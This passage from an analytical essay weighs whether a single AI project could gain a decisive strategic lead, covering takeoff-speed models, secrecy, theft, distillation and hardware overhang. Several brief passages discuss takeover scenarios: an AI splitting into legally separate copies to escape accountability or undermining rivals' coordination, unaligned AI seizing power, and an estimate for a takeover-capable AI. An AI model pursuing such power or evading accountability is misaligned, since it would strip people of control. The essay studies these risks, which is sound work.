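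Hanson thinks this very unlikely because innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. He sees intelligence as the ability to do a great many mental tasks, each relying on many separately refined parts, so no single discovery would improve all of them at once. In nine years of AI research, as Grace quotes him, he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices, and he found that getting many details right mattered more.

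Grace noticed that Bostrom's own account supports part of this. If the outside world supplies most of a system's improvement before the crossover, other projects in that world are probably improving at a similar rate. Bostrom would answer that much of the world's talent is not working on the frontrunner's system, so a project can contribute more to its own system than the world does. That is true, but it explains only why a project might advance mainly by its own efforts, not why it would advance faster than everyone else combined.

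In 2014 Christiano said a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity, which would make it equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar team. That is about a sixth of the world output given in Bostrom's book. Christiano called it a modest fraction of the total, and added that a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. If productivity rose in step with capability, a 10,000-fold gain would take just over 13 doublings. A project with a six-month lead would have to double its capability about every two weeks, which is at or close to the speed of Bostrom's fast takeoff. A project with a four-year lead would have to double it only every three and a half months.

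Christiano also thought ordinary incentives would spread the technology. A small group can usually earn more by selling or leasing an invention to the rest of society than by using it alone. In wartime the group might refuse to sell to the enemy, but its allies would want access, and coalitions would form until only a handful of factions remained.

The commenter who replied that only some resources matter, and that the team could steal them, also suggested how. The AI could split itself into legally separate copies, so that nobody could hold it responsible for what they did, or it could damage its opponents' ability to work together, as the Italian mafia has done with the police. Christiano's own exception was a change that took the world by surprise. If it suddenly became clear that AI research was worth more than almost anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might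 end up with 90%. The change would have to be fast and unexpected, because otherwise others would have bought in beforehand.

Surprise now looks less likely, and team size looks like less of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A developer spending a hundred billion dollars a year would need a hundredfold gain rather than Christiano's 10,000-fold, which means doubling every four weeks of a six-month lead instead of every two. Chan and colleagues also estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Its human staff number in the thousands. One project could therefore plausibly do more AI research than the whole field does now, which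 is much of what Hanson doubted.

Its rivals, however, own similar computers and could do the same as soon as they had a comparable system. The project is therefore competing largely with the next few developers, and the question is again how much it can improve before they catch up. Christiano made a related point in a 2018 essay quoted in the comments on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*. A system under training often goes from hopeless to impressive within days, but this is little evidence about the speed of takeoff. That speed depends on how much better a finished AGI is than the ones before it, and most inventions follow slightly worse versions of themselves. He thought nuclear weapons were the best exception, for particular physical reasons such as the enormous gap between the energy in chemical and nuclear reactions.

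### Davidson's estimate of takeoff

Bostrom had no data for estimating how long takeoff would last, and the 2018 critic complained that his arguments for a fast one were circular, since each assumed that some crucial step would go quickly. Tom Davidson (2023) tried to derive the duration from measurable trends instead, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them.

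His model tracks effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. The 10,000-fold increase would take almost six years at a steady fivefold and two years at a steady hundredfold. The growth comes partly from rising investment and partly from AI itself. Davidson thought that by the start of takeoff AI would probably be doing 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, speeding up the research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. That factor would keep rising, and in his simulations automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

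Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He stressed that these figures were not robust, as they depend heavily on how much training AGI needs. When he reduced that requirement by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from 25% to 40%.

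The 10,000-fold gap is the weakest part of the model, and Davidson gave arguments for both a smaller and a larger one. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, so a small increase in scale might produce a large increase in ability, which would make the gap smaller. The gap might be larger because machines already do perhaps 80% of the mental work people did in 1700, when most worked in farming, using methods that come nowhere near doing all of it. AI might likewise do the easiest fifth of today's work long before the rest.

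Davidson's three-year takeoff ends at roughly human-level AI, where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson thought that the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, would probably take less than a year unless people chose to slow it down. On Bostrom's scale that is a moderate takeoff, close to his example of the two cyclists. A frontrunner with a six-month lead could therefore compete with its follower for years on the way to AGI and still pull decisively ahead between AGI and superintelligence.

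Davidson expected AI's effects on the economy to come more slowly than its abilities. If developers aligned AGI, he thought AI would take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers. Unaligned AI could have its effect suddenly, when it tried to take power.

Later work has mostly split his figure into the time before AI research is fully automated and the time after. For the earlier part, *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. For the later part, Davidson suggested in a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, that software progress might become ten times as fast. Davidson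 and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then modelled that stage separately, including how soon additional researchers start to get in one another's way and how far software is from its limits.

These models are sensitive to their assumptions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that changing just one of the AI Futures model's 33 parameters could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces those 33 parameters with eight.

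Davidson also considered takeoff within AI research alone, from when AI can do 20% of the tasks to when it can do all of them. He gave a 30% chance that this would take less than three years and a 70% chance that it would take less than ten. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. This suggests that the takeoff may already have begun, although completing 26% of one company's work is not quite the same as being able to do 20% of all AI research tasks.

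Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if research kept paying off at the rates estimated from past data and no other bottleneck appeared. Once the leader had kept up that pace for six months, a project six months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes five years. They consider the evidence mixed on the most obvious bottleneck, computing power for experiments.

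## Theory: whether a lead grows or shrinks as progress speeds up

The calculations so far have held the lead fixed in calendar time, so a follower six months behind stays six months behind however fast both projects move. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, based an argument on a similar assumption in 2019 and later withdrew it. Correcting this mistake changes which projects could expect to win.

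### Thirty years ahead

In an essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo granted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He disputed the conclusion, drawn by many who accepted the slogan, that no single project could win because growth would be continuous and spread across many firms.

Kokotajlo's first premise is that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had a military advantage of at least 400 Elo points over the entire world of 30 years earlier. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. He imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a squadron of fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until its ammunition ran out. Kokotajlo needed only the ability to win, which these examples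 support better than the ability to occupy a planet.

Under the second premise, the required lead shrinks from thirty years in proportion to the speed of progress. Three years should be enough if progress is ten times as fast as in the industrial era, and 0.3 years if it is a hundred times as fast.

Finally, Kokotajlo used a toy model to show that one project could keep such a lead. Each project discovers innovations, chooses whether to publish them, and can use its own private innovations and everyone's public ones. The project with the most private innovations can therefore use the most innovations in total, even if the rest of the world discovers far more. This was his answer to the objection from Hanson and others that a winner would have to out-innovate everyone else combined. If having more innovations also helps a project discover new ones faster, the gap widens.

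A project can hoard only if its secrets don't leak and its funding lasts. Kokotajlo thought that if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and the pressure to make money would not increase as much, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. However, a whole economy has far more places for secrets to leak from than one company does, and England's secrets had decades to leak. Kokotajlo also doubted that the followers could easily pool their research against the leader, since he thought AI progress came largely from rare individuals talking face to face. If the followers did manage it, their coalition would be another project that might win.

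Kokotajlo concluded that, even if Christiano's slogan was right, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In his illustration, the top companies "go quiet" and the leader is a year ahead, but spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He compared those six months to 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. It meets his own thirty-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

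### The retraction

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a world, and that leads of that length were fairly common. But he gave up his argument that a project could keep such a lead, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in calendar time.

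Suppose public research produces 90 useful ideas a year and the leader has 270 private ones. A follower that relies on public research needs three years to collect as many. If everything goes ten times as fast, public research produces 900 ideas a year, and the follower collects 270 in 3.6 months without any leaks. Even if the leader adds 100 private ideas a year at this speed, a tenth of all the new ideas it gets, and the follower finds none of its own, the lead is still under eight months after three years.

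The argument still fails because the speed-up shrinks the lead a project needs by the same factor as the lead it has. Before the speed-up, the project was three years ahead and needed to be thirty years ahead. Afterwards it is 0.3 years ahead and needs to be three, so it still has a tenth of the lead it needs. To keep a three-year lead at ten times the speed, it would need a stock of private ideas equal to thirty years of progress at the old speed, and no country built up such a stock during the industrial era.

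Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case in which every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind provided 90% of the push on both cars. The leader then gains a little distance but loses most of its three-second lead.

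He still considered a decisive lead possible. He thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he did not derive the figure. One commenter asked whether a project's power might depend on how many ideas ahead it is, rather than how much time. Kokotajlo replied that this might well be a better model, and that he would like to see historical data on it.

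### The two cases in numbers

The retraction applies when projects speed up because of progress they share. The result is very different if each project speeds up because of its own system's work. A simple model of this makes the leader's capability proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of months until its capability curve becomes vertical. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. A follower three months behind has capability proportional to 1/(*T* + 3), so the leader is 1 + 3/*T* times as capable.

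Suppose instead that public research advances both projects along the same curve, and that the leader's private ideas keep it a third more capable than the follower throughout. The follower then reaches the leader's current level after a quarter of the remaining time.

| Time left for the leader | Own feedback: leader's advantage (lead stays at 3 months) | Shared progress: leader's lead (advantage stays at 1.3 times) |
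|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.3 times | 10 weeks |
| 3 months | 2 times | 3 weeks |
| 1 month | 4 times | 8 days |
| 0.1 month | 31 times | 18 hours |

The two pairs of projects look similar at nine months. By the last row, one leader is far ahead of its follower, while the other has less than a day to use its advantage. The last row is the least realistic, because a system with a tenth of a month left would have to double its capability in a day and a half, whereas developers now take months to train a new model.

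Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, applies the same kind of equation to national economies. If countries don't trade with or copy one another, the one that starts out largest grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99% of world output. The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries can copy the leader. Followers grew quickly in the twentieth century because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

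### Where a project's progress comes from

Which column is closer to the truth depends on how much of a leading project's improvement comes from its own discoveries. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer. Improvements common to the whole field show up as an effect of the date, and a company's private methods show up as an effect of the developer.

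Shared progress over the period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. Private methods mattered too, especially for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. But training compute for the best models rose almost 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

This fits neither column neatly. A project with more chips can keep its lead even if all its methods leak, because rivals can't copy chips the way they can copy ideas, while a project with better secrets and fewer chips may not. The study has some relevant limits. It excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it relies on outside estimates of the computing power behind several proprietary models, although the main result holds without them. It also covers a period when AI did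 very little of the research.

Public ideas may also help some projects more than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that some innovations, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more computing power the larger the training run. Testing whether an idea works at scale also takes a lot of computing power, so a rich laboratory can get more from a published paper than a poor one. However, poorer laboratories have a stronger reason to gamble on radical ways of saving computing power, because a failed training run costs them less.

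A frontier company might also publish so little that its followers slow down. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how systems trained on small budgets catch up with expensive ones, allows for this. It finds that the cheaper systems still catch up in the long run, provided shared progress does not stop. However, catching up eventually would do little for a follower if takeoff were over in a year.

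Automation should move AI research towards the own-feedback case, which becomes dominant at Bostrom's crossover. Judging by Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026, the leading companies seem to be part of the way there. But if a project sells access to its system, its rivals' researchers can use the system too, and some of the progress is shared again.

### Publication

When a project publishes its ideas, its rivals get them immediately. In 2017, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if developers were still that open, or more so, near the end of the race, they would all have the same algorithms and differ mainly in computing power and data. More projects would then be close to the front, and the leader would have a smaller lead.

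Bostrom was most concerned about how a smaller lead would affect safety. The leader would have less time to finish its safety work before a less careful project overtook it. It would also need a large lead to use a safe but much slower system. A project whose safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one can accept that disadvantage only if it is well ahead, and then perhaps only until it finds a better method or an agreement stops the others. If there are enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

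Openness also has benefits. It makes a small group less likely to keep the gains from AI for itself, lets outsiders find safety problems that the developers have missed, and gives projects less reason to hurry if they expect to share in a rival's success. Bostrom saw a possible compromise in being open early and closed late, since ideas published early would have spread by the end of the race anyway. But he noted that a project which can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share anything. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good as long as it gave away little else.

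A published idea still takes time and effort to copy, so even complete openness would leave the originator a short lead. Rivals can also learn about unpublished ideas from a product. According to Forethought, OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power to answer, because rivals then knew what to look for. *Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a repeating pattern in which one laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. If this pattern holds, the lead depends on how often new methods appear and how long each takes to copy.

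### Staff and theft

Ideas also leave laboratories when researchers change jobs. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four years there, and that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab, another company started by former OpenAI staff, had stayed three to four years on average. Contracts do not fully prevent ideas from spreading this way. A company can forbid researchers to take documents, but they will still remember which approaches failed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience.

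The most detailed study of the problem, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), identifies 44 ways an outsider might obtain a laboratory's methods. The experts RAND consulted thought that even weak adversaries could exploit human weaknesses such as careless conversation. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The central idea of the Transformer, for example, is compact enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call.

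Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower whose algorithms are six months out of date needs about 1.7 times as much computing power to match the leader, and one whose algorithms are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much. A follower that stole the missing ideas would not need the extra computing power. Some ideas stay valuable for years, while others lose their value within weeks because someone else discovers them independently or something better replaces them.

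A thief who takes a finished model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run that model but may not know how to make the next one. Stolen methods are useful for several generations of models, but only to a project that already has the computing power, data and engineers to apply them. Similarly, Soviet spies could supply the design of an atomic bomb but not the uranium.

The RAND team thinks most frontier developers may already take the basic security measures, which are ordinary good practice in the industry. Keeping methods secret from the most capable states would require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might be impossible without a government's help. Protecting ideas also interferes with daily work more than guarding a single file of weights does, because ideas are spread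 across so many conversations and documents. A project as closed as MIRI wanted would therefore slow its own research while trying to preserve its lead.

### Distillation

Followers can also learn from a leader's model without access to its laboratory. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but rivals can do it too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach.

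The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, making development significantly faster and cheaper. In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, found strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation on American models, but considered it far from the only reason for their progress (Toner, 2026).

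There are technical reasons to think distillation closes only part of a gap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that the imitator learns from situations the stronger model encounters. On a long task, the imitator's own mistakes lead it into different situations, for which it has no examples to follow, because it has copied the stronger model's answers but not its ability to recover from errors. A follower can therefore come close on many benchmarks while remaining worse at long tasks, so test scores may make a lead look shorter than it is.

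Laboratories have started to slow down accounts that seem to be extracting data and to disrupt the proxy networks that hide them. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that direct extraction may be fairly simple to stop, but that a rival can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to prevent.

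### Selling access or keeping the system in-house

A rival can distill a model only once people outside the laboratory can use it. *How useful is the information you get* notes that OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months in internal use before release. A rival that waits for the release therefore starts training at least that far behind. If research became ten times as fast and companies still waited seven months, each release would lag the laboratory's latest work by almost six years of progress at today's pace.

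Some AI researchers expect companies to hold back more. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear opinion on what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release. One thought companies would sell smaller versions and keep their largest models back, partly for fear of distillation. Participants also mentioned factors that would work against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a habit of boasting.

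A project that hoards its technology needs revenue more than it did in 2019. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could live on its investors' money for about five years, but frontier development now costs far more than DeepMind was losing then. If computing power drives most progress at the frontier, a project that refuses to sell may not be able to buy enough of it to stay ahead. It could avoid this by selling the system's services while hiding its methods, as search engines do, or by finding a government willing to fund it.

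Kokotajlo and Davidson returned to leaks in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that human engineers take about as long to dissect a rival's product no matter how fast the rival is progressing. If the rival progressed a hundred times faster than normal, what they learned would be out of date before they could use it. He also argued that spying would yield little once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since the copier also has AI and starts with more clues. Kokotajlo turned out to have a different follower in mind, one with no comparable AI or with AI several months behind.

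Kokotajlo's argument is persuasive for a follower like that. Even if the follower needed only a month to copy a product, the leader would make the equivalent of eight years' progress in that month. But his argument assumes that the lead is already long enough to deprive the follower of good AI. Davidson pointed out that if two leading projects are nearly level and compete for customers, the companies further behind can rent almost the best AI available and use it to copy the leaders' products.

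## Theory: hardware overhang and how soon rivals could follow

A follower that has copied the leader's methods still needs enough computing power to use them. Some early writers on AI strategy thought this might not be an obstacle, because by the time anyone worked out how to write an AGI, computers might be far more powerful than an AGI needed. They called this surplus a hardware overhang, or a computing overhang. With an overhang, the first project could run a huge number of copies of its AGI almost immediately, but any rival that learned its methods could do the same.

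### A late discovery on fast computers

Several well-known AI researchers had forecast that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that the software would follow within about twenty years, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the assumption that good hardware leads to good software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their conference talk, Sandberg (2010) pointed out that computers had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. New algorithms depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must run one after another, so he thought that 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 people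 working for ten.

If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, and hardware growth will at first limit the AI's progress. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving long after they are powerful enough to run a human-level AI. Whoever finds the right algorithms can then run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg concluded that anyone pessimistic about software should expect AGI to come late and then transform the world very suddenly. He found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

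To see how large the surplus could be, suppose a given budget buys twice as much computing power every two years, and AGI software arrives 20 years after a project could first afford hardware equal to one human brain. The same budget would then buy about a thousand brains' worth of hardware, so the project could run a thousand copies of the AGI on the first day, and a rival with a thousandth of the budget could run one copy.

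Anna Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), emphasised that the first AGI might think far faster than a human, because software runs faster on faster hardware while a biological mind runs at a fixed rate. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon described AIs being copied across the world's cheap hardware until they outnumbered people. Bostrom used the same idea in *Superintelligence* as a reason to think takeoff might be fast.

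A better algorithm can also make existing hardware do more, which is how LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines an overhang. Its example comes from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, who found that computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the algorithmic gain works out to about a doubling every year over those 15 years. A gain that gradual gives rivals time to adjust, whereas the argument for a sudden takeoff depends on much of the gain coming at once.

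### Running an AGI and training one

The 2010 argument did not distinguish between the hardware needed to create an AGI and the hardware needed to run it. The distinction matters little if an AGI is a program that people write by hand, but today's developers train their systems, and training one takes far more computation than running a single copy. There can therefore be an overhang for running an AGI, for training one, or for both.

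Even when hardware is the bottleneck to building AGI, a developer can now have a hardware overhang for running copies of it, because training a system takes far more chips than running one copy. Suppose that training the first AGI takes 100,000 chips for three months, and that each copy needs ten chips. On the day training ends, the developer can run 10,000 copies on the same chips. Sandberg's argument for a gentle start therefore fails for trained systems, because it depends on the first project having no computing power to spare for copies. Chan and colleagues assume this kind of overhang when they estimate that one developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

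Better software would enlarge the overhang. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems doing AI research could improve software fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. If these systems cut the compute needed to run each copy by a factor of ten, the developer in the example could run 100,000 copies on its existing chips.

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen, who study how to keep advanced AI under control, estimated a chance of about 60% that a developer could build an AI capable of taking over the world before AI had helped expand chip production more than tenfold. Their estimate assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040. Whether a leader needs more chips affects how much it can do alone, because new chip factories take years to build and depend on outsiders such as ASML, the Dutch company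 that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If the leader needed new factories, its plans would become obvious, and the Dutch government might get a say in them.

They also described a way to get more AI chips without building new factories. At the time, AI used only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, so AI companies could expand their share almost sevenfold by outbidding the makers of phones and other devices. This overhang is limited, and AI companies have been using it up.

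### Who gains from spare hardware

A hardware overhang for running AGI helps the frontrunner most, because thousands of copies can work on the next system at once, which shortens takeoff. Followers cannot run any copies until they have an AGI of their own. If a follower steals the finished system, the overhang helps the follower too. In the example above, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could immediately run 1,000 copies.

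An overhang for training mainly helps the followers, since the frontrunner has already trained its AGI. If a university's computers were enough to train one, thousands of groups could follow as soon as they knew how, which is the worry behind Yudkowsky's remark that GPUs are everywhere. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2012, when three researchers won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet. They had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, which any laboratory that wanted to catch up could afford. They published the method, and a year later most of the leading entries used similar networks.

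If both overhangs exist, the outcome depends on whether the frontrunner's secret stays secret until its takeoff is complete. If it doesn't, the frontrunner may have dozens of rivals before then.

### The search for precedents

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched for similar cases in other technologies to investigate an objection to pausing AI development. The objection is that if governments banned progress in AI for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train much larger systems as soon as the ban ended, and capabilities might jump.

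Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, for a steady trend that stopped for some outside reason, such as a war or a ban, then caught up quickly because an important input had improved in the meantime. No technology fitted this pattern well. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend before another pause.

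A commenter on the post suggested warships as an example of hardware overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships for over a decade while aircraft improved, and during the Second World War the US Navy expanded its aircraft carrier fleet about eightfold. Heninger checked and found that some of the available data on navies were wrong by a factor of ten. In any case, a navy's size depends mostly on how much a country decides to spend, and the United States was at war.

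Heninger offered several reasons why overhangs might be rare after a ban. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and researchers move to other fields during the ban, and suppliers have less reason to improve an input when a major customer stops buying. All of these reasons would apply to a pause in AI, and they make a sudden jump afterwards less likely than many people assumed.

They count much less against Shulman and Sandberg's argument, in which progress stalls because nobody knows how to write the software. Heninger deliberately excluded such technical stalls. Two of the excluded cases, optical cables and particle accelerators, went through slow periods that ended when engineers found new designs. One transition in optical cables required three changes at once, and performance rose quickly to its earlier trend once engineers had made all three. This resembles a software breakthrough,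 except that performance did not leap far past the trend. Heninger also noticed that jumps in technology more often follow accelerating growth than a pause, which is weak evidence against a long stall followed by a sudden takeoff.

The search also does not show how soon a second project would follow. Its graphs mostly record the best performance anyone had achieved, or an industry's average cost and output, rather than how far behind the next developer was.

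### How long a shortage of chips delays a follower

Without a training overhang, a follower that knows the method may still have to wait until it has enough computing power to use it. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much computing power as the follower when it trains the first AGI. Each year, better algorithms divide the computation needed by *a*, and the follower's computing power grows by a factor of *g*. The follower can train its own AGI after log *R* / log(*a* × *g*) years.

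Suppose the computation needed for AGI falls threefold a year and everyone's computing power doubles. The follower's computing power then grows sixfold a year relative to the requirement. If it has a third of the leader's computing power when the leader reaches AGI, it needs log 3 / log 6 years, or about 7 months, to follow. If it has a tenth, it needs about 15 months. The leader's later growth does not affect these figures, because the follower only has to meet the requirement for AGI.

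The table compares this example with two others. In the middle column, computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, close to the recent worldwide rate. In the last column, the leader and everyone else keep their improvements secret and the follower finds none of its own, so it must wait for its supply of chips to grow.

| Follower's computing power | Need falls threefold, chips double | Need falls threefold, chips grow 3.3-fold | No new algorithms, chips double |
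|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 7 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| A tenth | 15 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| A twenty-fifth | 22 months | 17 months | 56 months |
| A hundredth | 31 months | 24 months | 80 months |

If good algorithms spread, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's chips is only two to two and a half years behind, and one with a thousandth is three to four years behind. A training overhang could therefore appear within a few years of the first AGI even if none existed at the start. This limits how long a frontrunner worried about careless rivals can rely on their shortage of chips.

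With a full training overhang, every serious rival already has enough computing power, so *R* no longer matters. The lag is then the time the method stays secret plus the time the follower needs for its own training run. When chips and secrets are both obstacles, the longer of the two delays sets the lag, because a follower can accumulate chips while it looks for the method. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips gains little from stealing the method after six months if it must wait 15 months for enough chips to use it. If the method stays secret for two years, the follower will have enough chips before it learns the method.

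The formula leaves out some ways to get around a chip shortage. A follower can train for longer on fewer chips. If the leader's training run takes three months, a follower with the same method and a third of the chips could finish in nine, six months behind if both started on the same day. A government might also combine the chips of several companies.

But a shortage of chips also slows the search for new methods, because AI researchers need computing power for experiments. Greenblatt and Mallen estimated, from some guesses and an informal poll, that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about two and a half times more slowly. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take two and a half years to make a discovery that took the leader one, if it had as many researchers and they were equally good. A project short of chips therefore relies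 more on other people's ideas, and it loses more when they keep those ideas secret.

### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold yearly fall in the example is close to most estimates for language models. Greenblatt and Mallen used three- to fourfold, counting improvements in every part of the process. Greenblatt would previously have said threefold, but raised the figure after DeepSeek released its efficient V3 model and reasoning models appeared. The estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite comes to about 2.8-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues measured shared progress of roughly 2.3-fold a year, which excludes each developer's private methods.

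Automated research could make the computation needed fall much faster than any of these figures imply. If it fell a hundredfold a year while chips still only doubled, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in five months, provided it had the new algorithms. If the leader's AI found them and the leader kept them secret, the follower would be closer to the table's last column, where catching up takes more than three years.

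Growth in the supply of chips is easier to measure. Emberson finds that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Josh You finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match it. Both rates are faster than the yearly doubling in the example, but they are worldwide figures, and a follower under export controls may not be able to buy its share.

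### The chips that projects have now

There is no training overhang for a system that needs as much compute to train as today's best models. Developers compete for scarce chips and spend sums that only the largest companies and governments can raise. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI developers, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years.

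Computing power differs widely between companies, even within one country. An older estimate in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives Google about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. At the recent growth rates in the table's middle column, DeepSeek's shortage of chips would put it about 8 to 12 months behind OpenAI and 14 months behind Google. These figures probably overstate the delay, because the larger companies do not use all their chips for training, and Google uses some of its share for work other than AI.

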